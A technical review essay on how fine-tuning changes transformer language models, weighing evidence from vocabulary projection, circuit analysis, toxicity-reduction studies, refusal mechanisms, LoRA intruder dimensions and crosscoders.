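In GPT-2 XL, the largest errors fell on the subject's tokens in the early layers and on the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Since projections are least reliable in early layers, some of the largest changes in an edit may be among the least readable.

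### Editing a fact without a backward pass

If the error is mostly the target token's vector, we should be able to skip backpropagation and add that vector directly. Katz and colleagues tried this and called it forward pass shift. They run the prompt once, record each neuron's activation m at the last token, and add ηmu_t to the neuron's value. They change only layer 35 of GPT-2 XL.

The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 CounterFact edits. Neighbouring prompts are similar prompts whose answers should stay the same. ROME and MEMIT are established editing methods.

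| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| Forward pass shift, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 |

A change built entirely from one token's vector has nearly the same effects as fine-tuning the same layer, including the damage to neighbouring prompts. But it does less harm to general text prediction. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 93.56 to 93.66 after the edit, and to 103.42 after fine-tuning.

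This is causal evidence that a word-like change can make the model give a new answer, but weaker evidence that the model has learned a fact. Adding the vector for "Paris" to a set of values makes "Paris" more likely whenever those neurons fire, which would explain why the model does worse on neighbouring prompts. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks of this kind can fail to distinguish editing knowledge from shifting the output. They also chose the layer and learning rate that worked best on this benchmark, so the figures are probably somewhat too favourable.

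### Why the film-review values were unreadable

Dar and colleagues trained GPT-2 through a new classification head, so the errors didn't start out as sums of token vectors. This may explain why they found no sentiment words in the writing weights. This explanation is an inference from the formulas above, and neither they nor Katz and colleagues report it.

If we replace the toy model's token output with a head that scores a review as positive using the vector (0.6, 0.8), the descent direction for a positive review is a multiple of that vector, whatever the tokens are.

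| Token | Vector | Token output, target "good" | Classification head, positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) | +1.00 | +0.6 |
| bad | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.6 |
| film | (0, 1) | −0.58 | +0.8 |

With the classification head, the top word is "film", even though the training was about praise and complaint. The update still works, because the head classifies (0.6, 0.8) as positive. But the head's vector started out random, and nothing forced it to line up with the word "good". A value that moves along the head's vector can therefore help the classifier without projecting to sentiment words.

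The reading weights don't have this problem. Their changes are sums of training inputs, and the head affects only the sign and size of each term. Positive and negative reviews produce errors of opposite sign, so a key moves roughly along the difference between the stream vectors from the two kinds of review. This tends to cancel what all reviews share and leave the contrast between praise and complaint.

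The trained head is the main difficulty for this explanation. It reads from the stream, so its vectors also move along training inputs, and its word lists contain sentiment words. Once the head has learned these directions, the errors it sends back should contain them too, and some sentiment words should appear in the values. The explanation holds only if the head's random initial weights still dominated the errors. Dar and colleagues describe the lists as showing the head's "finetuning vector", which could mean only the change from those initial weights. If the full vector also yields sentiment words, the explanation is doubtful, especially for the top layer.

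One could test this explanation directly by training the same layers on the same reviews through the token output. Each review would end with "This film is", and the model would be trained to continue with "good" or "bad" while the embedding matrix stayed frozen. If the explanation is right, the changes in the values should now project to sentiment words. They should also do so if one keeps the classification head but freezes its vector at the difference between the vectors for "good" and "bad". If the changes stayed unreadable in both experiments, something else would have to be the cause.

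### From one step to thousands

Fine-tuning usually uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step, this leaves little more than each entry's sign. In the toy model, the direction (1.00, −0.58) becomes (1, −1), and "film" drops to −1, level with "bad". Taking signs turns a single outer product into another outer product, but it generally doesn't turn a sum of several into a sum of the same number. The change to a key is then no longer an exact combination of training inputs, and the change to a value is no longer an exact combination of errors. The leading words may still be the same, since a long vector of normally distributed numbers has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the vector of its signs.

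Errors also change as they pass backward through the layers. If a layer adds F(x) to the residual stream, an error δ above the layer becomes δ + δJ below it, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. The first term keeps the token directions unchanged. The second depends on the layer's own weights and need not resemble any token, and each further layer adds another such term. Katz and colleagues say it remains unclear whether errors in the early layers share the token space of the later ones.

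A batch of 32 texts with 200 tokens each contributes 6,400 outer products to the gradient of a weight matrix. That is far more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 base, so the number of outer products no longer limits the gradient's rank. Nobody can recover the individual vectors from the sum either, because many different sets of vectors produce the same matrix.

Only what the steps have in common remains readable. When training goes through the token output, the errors for a given context average to the model's predictions minus the frequencies of the next tokens. Early in fine-tuning, the values should therefore move towards tokens that are more common in the training data than the base model predicted. Later steps are harder to predict because the inputs and the errors both change as the model learns.

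*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) works out the first sum exactly for pretraining from scratch, using a simplified transformer whose parameters all start at zero. The first gradient step stores a table with one row per token. Each row holds the average distribution of the tokens that follow that token, weighted by the token's frequency and centred so that the row sums to zero. An update averaged over a whole dataset can therefore still be readable to a person. But fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so the inputs and errors that make up its first updates come from computations the base model already performs.

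## The view that fine-tuning redirects existing computations

A base model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may be able to change what the model does without changing much of what it represents. On this view, the base model's representations and most of its computations survive, and fine-tuning changes which of them the model uses and how strongly. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew, or worked out, how a model performed a task and then looked for the same computations after fine-tuning.

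### A wrapper over an existing skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch so that they knew which skills the models had. In their main experiment, a formal grammar generates strings of letters, and tokens at the start of each string specify a task, such as counting a particular letter. Pretraining included far more examples of counting "a" than of counting "b". The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count only "b".

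In a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model that could count "a" could find the number of "b"s by adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small added step like this a wrapper. Whether the model relied on this shortcut depended on its pretraining. If only 0.1 per cent of the counting examples in pretraining had involved "b", the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. If 30 per cent had, it learned to count "b" properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings.

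In the models that took the shortcut, the old skill was still there. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of "a"s. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill and lowered accuracy on the new task. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of "a"s from the intermediate layers about as well as before fine-tuning. They did worse on a model that had rarely practised "b" before it was fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates, a tenth of the pretraining rate, so the old computation had started to erode there.

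In the last test, the researchers trained the models to count "a" again after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on "b". Models with a lot of early training on "b" recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count "b" took 4,500 steps, and only succeeded at the higher learning rate. The models with little early training on "b", which provide the clearest evidence for a wrapper, therefore had the smallest advantage over the comparison model.

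Jain and colleagues repeated the reverse test on language models that write short children's stories. They used several methods to fine-tune these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, and used a GPT-3.5 classifier to count the stories with twists. Some of the deletion methods hardly worked, so quick recovery after those is unsurprising. The fairest comparison uses a method that cut twists to 12 per cent of stories, the same rate as in a control model that had never been trained on any. After 30 steps of retraining, 56 per cent of the fine-tuned model's stories had twists, compared with 31 per cent of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44 per cent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. So the fine-tuned model had kept something useful for writing twists, though it still needed some training to use it.

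### The same circuit, working better

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) looked for the same circuit in Meta's Llama-7B (2023) and three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without it.

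The task is to track which object is in which box. The text lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. The two arithmetic models reach 82 per cent, though their fine-tuning data had nothing to do with boxes.

To find the circuit, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B on a text with random boxes and objects. They copied activations from that run into a run on the original text, one path between components at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group, at an earlier mention of the box label, gathers information about the surrounding phrase. The second uses this information at the final mention of the label to detect the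 right object's position in the list. The third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to find and retrieve the object.

The circuit mostly carries the position of the right answer, not the object or the box label. The researchers showed this by copying in activations from a text where the right answer came third. The model then named the third object in the list it was given, whatever that object was.

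They tested the circuit in each model by replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output, and left all the feed-forward layers intact.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads only | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

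Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. The groups also kept their roles in all the fine-tuned models, so the old circuit survived. But the share retained overstates the circuit's part in the improvement. Goat gained 16 percentage points over Llama, and the original 72 heads account for only 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones, and the extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

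To locate the source of the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Llama and Goat on the same text and replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. Patching from FLoat gave similar results.

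I think this experiment is better evidence that the two models share coordinates than it is about where the improvement lies. Llama's remaining layers could use Goat's vectors without any conversion, even though they had never trained with them. If fine-tuning had rotated the residual stream, the transplanted vectors would have been close to noise. But the fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their output also reflects every improvement in the earlier parts. The experiment shows that the gain passes through these heads, but training may have changed something earlier. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the extra heads and better use of the old ones both contribute.

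Llama could already do the task fairly well, which may have made fine-tuning likely to build on existing computations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, and chose tasks that the base models did badly, such as arithmetic, number sequences and least common multiples. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and identified the circuit at each checkpoint by keeping the 5 per cent of connections between components that mattered most to the answer. The circuit's components stayed much the same, but its connections changed two to three times as fast as the components did, mainly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a new circuit forms.

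Some of the gap between component and connection turnover comes from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its many connections does, so connections would turn over faster even if the changes were random. Old components with new connections also fit the idea of redirection quite well. But the result does count against the narrower claim that fine-tuning leaves the circuit unchanged and makes it work more strongly.

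### Toxic weights that stay in place

The study most relevant to reading weights as words is about toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 medium that told toxic comments from harmless ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They then picked the 128 feed-forward value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these project to recognisable word lists. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", one in layer 18 promotes "whining", "idiots" and "smug", and one in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash".

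These vectors affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the layer 19 vector from the final residual stream lowered it to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation, using pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with the harmless one labelled as preferred. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, with little damage to the model's general language ability. Yet the weights had hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Projecting the toxic value vectors after training would therefore produce the same insults as before.

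After training, these vectors activate less often because the stream arriving at the toxic neurons has shifted away from their keys. The shift is the sum of tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. To check that the toxic vectors still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven of them by ten, which makes the neurons respond more strongly, and toxicity went back up to 0.458.

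Most of the earlier value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift they produced. GPT-2's nonlinearity gives idle neurons a slightly negative activation, which reverses the value vector's contribution. Lee and colleagues were surprised by the opposite movement, but it follows from the gradient formula of Katz and colleagues, in which a negative activation also reverses the change in the value. Projecting the change in a value vector onto the vocabulary therefore gives a list of words but doesn't show whether training made them more or less likely. That also depends on the sign of the neuron's activation on the texts in question, which the weights alone don't determine.

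### How much of the effect is in the toxic neurons?

The experiment with the seven keys shows that the toxic vectors can still produce toxic text, but not that preference training worked mainly by keeping their activations low. Strengthening the same keys would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, tested that explanation in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each base model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average levels measured after preference training and changed nothing else.

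The table gives average toxicity scores. They come from a different scoring tool, so the GPT-2 figures don't match those of Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Base | After preference training | Base, toxic neurons quietened | Base, probe direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
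| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.350 |

Reducing the toxic neurons' activation accounts for 24 per cent of the effect in GPT-2, 17 per cent in Mistral, and about 3 per cent in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts in activation across all the feed-forward neurons. After training, 52 to 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancel, leaving a net reduction.

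Yang and colleagues reproduced most or all of the reduction in toxicity by copying over the new activations of the neurons that had shifted in the helpful direction. I wouldn't give this much weight, because the copying involves around half of all the feed-forward neurons and leaves out those that worked against the reduction. In GPT-2 and Mistral, it therefore reduces toxicity further than the training did.

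These two studies show two limits on what we can learn about a fine-tuned model from vocabulary projection. First, projecting the model's weights can reveal content that no longer governs its behaviour, because the weights that produce the content are intact but something upstream keeps them inactive. An auditor who read the toxic value vectors would wrongly conclude that the training had failed. Second, the decisive change may consist of so many small shifts that no single word list shows it. In this fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, the change in any one of the 98,304 feed-forward neurons hardly matters.

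The sum of the shifts may still be readable. In all four models, the probe direction projects mostly to swear words. Subtracting that one direction from the final residual stream achieves between half and more than nine-tenths of the reduction from preference training (last column of the table). So a word-like direction can produce much of the same reduction, even though the training never stored it in one place. This is a reason to look at activation differences, which add up the effects of all the weight changes on a given text.

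The distributed change in GPT-2 looks unlike the handful of neurons that Jain and colleagues could prune. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains the difference. Preference training penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, which favours many tiny adjustments. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it can make a large change in one place. This seems plausible, but the two experiments also differ in model, task and data, and nobody has varied the penalty alone.

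### Refusal depends on the training method

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that different training methods produce different mechanisms for the same behaviour, whereas we might expect much the same mechanism if fine-tuning only redirected what a base model already had. The paper compares three ways of training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, supervised fine-tuning on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method.

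They first computed a direction for each model by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. All three training methods changed this direction from the base model's. In all three model families, the directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning.

They then tested which components cause refusal. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with its value on a harmless prompt, and recorded how far the scores moved from refusing towards complying. An effect of 1 means the replacement switches the model completely from refusing to complying, and a negative effect means the component had been reducing refusal.

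In Llama, the strongest component after supervised fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it was the feed-forward part of layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward layers. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave similar positive effects in every component tested. Training with reasoning left the attention heads with almost no effect and gave two late feed-forward layers large effects in opposite directions. The methods differed less in Qwen, where feed-forward layers dominated regardless of method.

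Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning installs a qualitatively different mechanism, but there are reasons to be cautious about this. After that training, Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so the decision to refuse or comply may come later in the text, which alone could change which components seem to matter. The training data also differed, with ORPO using 11,179 safety prompts and the other methods using 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. The measurements are also noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the ranking of components was stable after training with reasoning (a correlation of 0.93) but not after supervised fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39).

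Even if the mechanisms differ, they needn't be new. The component analysis compares the fine-tuned models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the base model already used the same components for something else. Nearly all the models showed some causal effect on refusal from the first layer, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the models had already learned to recognise harmful content in pretraining. I think the most natural reading is that the recognition comes from the base model and the training method determines how the fine-tuned model gets from there to a refusal. If so, knowing the base model's circuits won't be enough to predict those of the fine-tuned model.

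### Small models and current systems

The counting experiments establish that fine-tuning can hide a skill without removing it. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice, because their design makes it likely. Jain and colleagues made sure the model had a relevant skill, planted a shortcut that used it, and trained on one narrow task at a low learning rate. In their results, the old skill weakened when the learning rate was higher and the new task was less familiar.

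The studies of natural language may not represent current fine-tuning. GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, and Prakash and colleagues examined one task in three models fine-tuned from a single base. Developers now fine-tune much more heavily. DeepSeek, for example, made its distilled reasoning models by training existing base models on 800,000 samples, many of them long chains of reasoning generated by a stronger model. Training on that scale is less likely to add only a thin wrapper, though nobody has shown that it does more. Reinforcement learning may differ, since it can leave most of a model's parameters unchanged.

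More recent work only partly settles whether these findings hold in larger models. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern of small, widespread shifts in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters as in GPT-2, so that result doesn't depend on a tiny model. But Nguyen and colleagues, who worked with models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, point out that studies of whether circuits stay consistent across scale stop at around 2.8 billion and have mixed results. Reverse fine-tuning may be the easiest of these tests to apply to larger systems, because the procedure only involves training the model and measuring how fast a behaviour returns. However, it also needs a comparison model that never had the skill, and nobody is likely to pretrain one for this purpose at the largest scales.

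### Shared coordinates, but not necessarily words

This view and Dar and colleagues' view that fine-tuning makes word-like changes both hold that the base and fine-tuned models share coordinates. If they didn't, cross-model patching would fail, and the toxic value vectors could hardly keep their word lists. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, similarly found that probes trained on base models still work on the fine-tuned versions.

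The two views differ on whether the difference between the models has word-like content. If fine-tuning mostly redirects existing computations, there is no particular reason to expect such content. "Add one to the number of 'a's" is easy to describe, but no token stands for it. The heads that Goat uses to track boxes carry a position in a list, so a perfect account of what training improved might contain no words about boxes, objects or arithmetic.

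Changes that redirect existing computations can still be readable. In the film-review experiment, sentiment words such as "pointless" and "wonderful" appeared only in the changes to reading weights. A layer that becomes more sensitive to these words without gaining new vocabulary in its writing weights is a good example of redirection, and the words describe what triggers it.

Toxicity training is a harder case for the word-like view because the changes are so small and widely spread. Lee and colleagues projected the value vectors, which hardly changed, rather than the differences between the vectors before and after training. Those differences might still be readable. Preference training acts through the token output, so it should move the value vectors toward or away from the vectors of the words that distinguish the preferred continuation from the rejected one. If the differences project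 to insults, preference training both redirects the model and leaves a readable trace. If they project to nothing recognisable, even training aimed at particular words can change a model's behaviour without those words being readable from the weight differences.

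## The view that fine-tuning adds features single tokens cannot name

This view holds that fine-tuning adds features no single token can name, so describing what a model has learned takes more than its vocabulary. Projecting a weight or an activation onto the vocabulary returns only tokens. But training might make a model respond differently to questions about the assistant's own life, or to prompts that contain a false claim. No single token stands for either change, and a list of thirty may not indicate it.

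### What a word list leaves out

A direction's scores on all tokens determine it exactly, but people read only the highest-scoring tokens. These are informative only when the direction lies close to the vectors of a few related tokens. If the scores are spread thinly over thousands of tokens, the top thirty look random.

Many concepts cannot be expressed by any single token. "Statute of limitations" takes at least three tokens, none of which has that meaning alone. Whether one statement contradicts another depends on how the two relate, not on which words they contain.

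Projection can also miss a vector that eventually promotes a particular word. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, points out that a hidden state may promote a token through a subspace that the unembedding matrix does not read, for example if a later layer converts the hidden state into the vector for "B".

Researchers can also name a direction by collecting the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. This can capture a context or a relation, but it depends on which texts the researchers search and how well they judge the pattern.

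The view claims both that fine-tuning adds new features and that single tokens can't name them, and each claim needs its own evidence. When Katz and colleagues added the vector for a new answer such as "Paris" to a set of neurons, the addition was new, but a single token fully described it. The attention heads that track boxes in Llama-7B encode a position in a list, which no token names, but the base model already had those heads.

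### Early evidence from encoder models

The first evidence came from encoders such as BERT, fine-tuned to classify texts. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, compared BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning on tasks that included film-review sentiment and hate speech. In each layer, they sorted the vectors of words in context into 600 clusters, and counted two clusters as matching if at least 95 per cent of the words in one also occurred in the other.

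After sentiment training, many clusters in the lower layers still matched those of the base model, but the overlap shrank with depth and disappeared near the top. Even in the embedding layer, only 52 per cent of BERT's clusters matched, 46 per cent of XLM-RoBERTa's and 38 per cent of ALBERT's. ALBERT changed the most, with almost no matches beyond its first two or three layers. Durrani and colleagues suggest this is because ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, which leaves it less capacity to keep old knowledge while learning a new task.

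In the upper layers, clusters of words drawn almost entirely from positive reviews, or almost entirely from negative ones, replaced the clusters that corresponded to parts of speech. The base models had only neutral clusters. When the researchers trained BERT to label parts of speech instead, up to 84 per cent of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech, compared with at most 23 per cent before.

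The sentiment clusters are a reasonable early example of a feature that tokens can't name. Each item in a cluster is one occurrence of a word in a particular sentence, so an ordinary word can belong to a positive cluster because of its context. The clusters are weaker evidence that fine-tuning added the feature, because clustering depends on the distances between vectors, and stretching a direction the base model already used for sentiment would also rearrange the clusters.

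Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, studied the directions along which a model's activations vary most. (Their "embedding space" contains the vectors of words in context, so it isn't the token space of Dar and colleagues.) They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to judge how similar two sentences are, then removed the 12 most dominant of the 768 directions. The table gives scores on the similarity task.

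| Model | All directions | Without the top 12 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 54.1 | 69.2 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 34.0 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 79.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the dominant directions hurt the model's performance. Afterwards, removing them made it worse, which suggests that they had come to carry information about the task. Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that the fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few directions, but the losses are only one or two points. Removing the 700 least dominant directions instead lowered BERT's score by about as much, to 82.9, so the model seems to hold the relevant information in both sets of directions. Fine-tuned BERT's score fell much further, to 64.4, when Rajaee and Pilehvar split the activations into 27 clusters and removed 12 directions from each.

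Rajaee and Pilehvar also leave open whether the models learned this information during fine-tuning or whether fine-tuning only made information from pretraining more prominent. The same question applies to larger models.

### New directions in LoRA weights

A weight matrix has dominant directions too. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each of which reads one direction and writes another, with a singular value that measures the term's strength. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these directions before and after training. Let x₁, x₂, … be the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

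maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, y doesn't closely resemble any single direction from the original decomposition.

The analysis covered the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA training on code or mathematics produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned model. The intruder dimensions emerged gradually during training, as their singular values grew and their directions shifted.

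Every intruder dimension y is a mixture of the pretrained singular vectors, because those vectors span the whole space. An equal mixture of 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them, so it would easily qualify as an intruder dimension.

The intruders also seem to matter more for what the model forgets than for what it learns. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the intruders' singular values after training, the models predicted pretraining text much better and did only slightly worse on the new task. If the intruders were the features that training was meant to add, performance on the new task should have dropped more. Full fine-tuning can match LoRA on many tasks without producing intruders, so they probably come from the low-rank method rather than from learning itself. Being new doesn't make them unreadable either, since an intruder could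 be a mixture of a few token vectors, which is roughly what training through the token output tends to produce.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) looked for new directions in activations instead. It trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Google's Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 instruction-following examples. It then trained a sparse autoencoder for each of six layers on the activation differences between the adapted model and the base. It compared these autoencoders with Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the base model. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features.

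The Gemma Scope dictionaries reconstructed the activation differences with errors 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the differences, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. The new dictionaries' errors were 0.34 to 0.65 times that size on held-out text. But Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, so it might have failed on differences between them whatever the adapters had learned.

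More seriously, the geometric comparison uses the wrong baseline for chance similarity. On average, a feature in the new dictionaries had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with its closest match in Gemma Scope. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions, but zero is the average for a single random pair. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.066. The study also found that the angles between the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two dictionaries averaged about 74°, compared with about 77° for random subspaces of that size.

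The new dictionaries are almost as unrelated to the old ones as random vectors would be, at every rank. The adapters may use unrelated directions, or most of the new features may have stayed close to their random starting values because the training set had only about a million activation vectors. Comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the base model would help tell these explanations apart. Prasanth K lists the lack of this comparison as a limitation, along with the use of a single random seed. The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so there was no new behaviour to trace to the new features, and the study is very weak evidence for the view.

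### Instructions that project to few words

Instruction-following is a better test because it produces obvious changes in behaviour and many instructions aren't about particular words. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas, adding a title or writing in capital letters. They ran an instruction-tuned Llama model on prompts with and without each instruction and averaged the differences in activations. Adding the resulting vector to the base model's middle or late layers made it follow the instruction more often.

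They also projected the vectors onto the vocabulary, which offered "only limited interpretability". Vectors for instructions about explicit structure gave some recognisable formatting tokens, while the others gave lists of tokens with no clear theme. A vector can therefore control a model's behaviour even when we can't tell how from its top tokens.

These activation vectors come from two prompts in the same model, not from comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. They show that the tuned model represents an instruction in a form that tokens describe poorly, but not that tuning created that form. The base model's response to the added vectors suggests that its later layers could already use them.

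A second experiment in the same paper examined weight changes more directly. Sun and colleagues copied the weights of single neurons and attention heads from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much each copy restored the instruction vector. For the capital-letters instruction, neurons in early layers contributed most, but their projections were abstract and harder to interpret than those of later neurons, which help turn the instruction into output.

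For all six instructions, ranking neurons by only the weights that read from the stream recovered much of the full importance ranking, while using only the weights that write to it did much worse. This fits the film-review experiment of Dar and colleagues, in which only the reading weights changed in a recognisable way. However, formatting instructions may have no equivalent of that experiment's sentiment words.

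### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder is a more direct way to look for added features because it learns one dictionary for both models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for a base model and a chat model.

Both models process the same text, and the researchers record their activations at the same layer. An encoder uses both activation vectors to compute a single number fⱼ for each feature j. This number is zero for most features on any given text. Because the models share this number, each feature is active for both models or for neither.

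Each model has its own decoder, which stores a vector dⱼ for every feature j. The crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activation by summing fⱼ dⱼ(base) over all features and adding a constant vector. It reconstructs the chat model's activation in the same way, using dⱼ(chat). Training reduces the errors of both reconstructions while keeping the number of active features small.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

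r = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)].

If a feature's base and chat vectors are equally long, r = 0.5, and if the base vector has length zero, r = 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is at least 0.9, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. A feature whose base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector has r = 0.9, so a chat-only feature can still have some presence in the base model.

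### When a shared feature looks new

The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖). Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the feature's activation is f, the penalty has weight λ, and the base vector has length b, the base model's part of the loss is

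f²(0.3 − b)² + λfb.

The best length for the base vector is 0.3 − λ/2f, or zero if that is negative. If λ/2f equals 0.3, the base vector gets length 0 and the chat vector gets length 0.7. The crosscoder then labels the feature chat-only, even though the base model represents the concept at 30 per cent of the chat model's strength.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the base model's version of a concept ends up in other features. Suppose the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two, one for each model, and both are active on the same texts. The penalty for the pair is the same as for the single shared feature, so training does not favor the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with a base-only and a chat-only feature that pointed in exactly the same direction.

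To detect these errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = argmin Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ(chat) − h(base)(xᵢ)‖²,

where h(base)(xᵢ) is the base activation on text xᵢ. They compute β for the chat model in the same way and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to the reconstruction error tells them which problem has occurred. A decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction, and a shrunken one appears in the error.

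The test used the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most failed the test. Many were as present in the base model's reconstruction as ordinary shared features.

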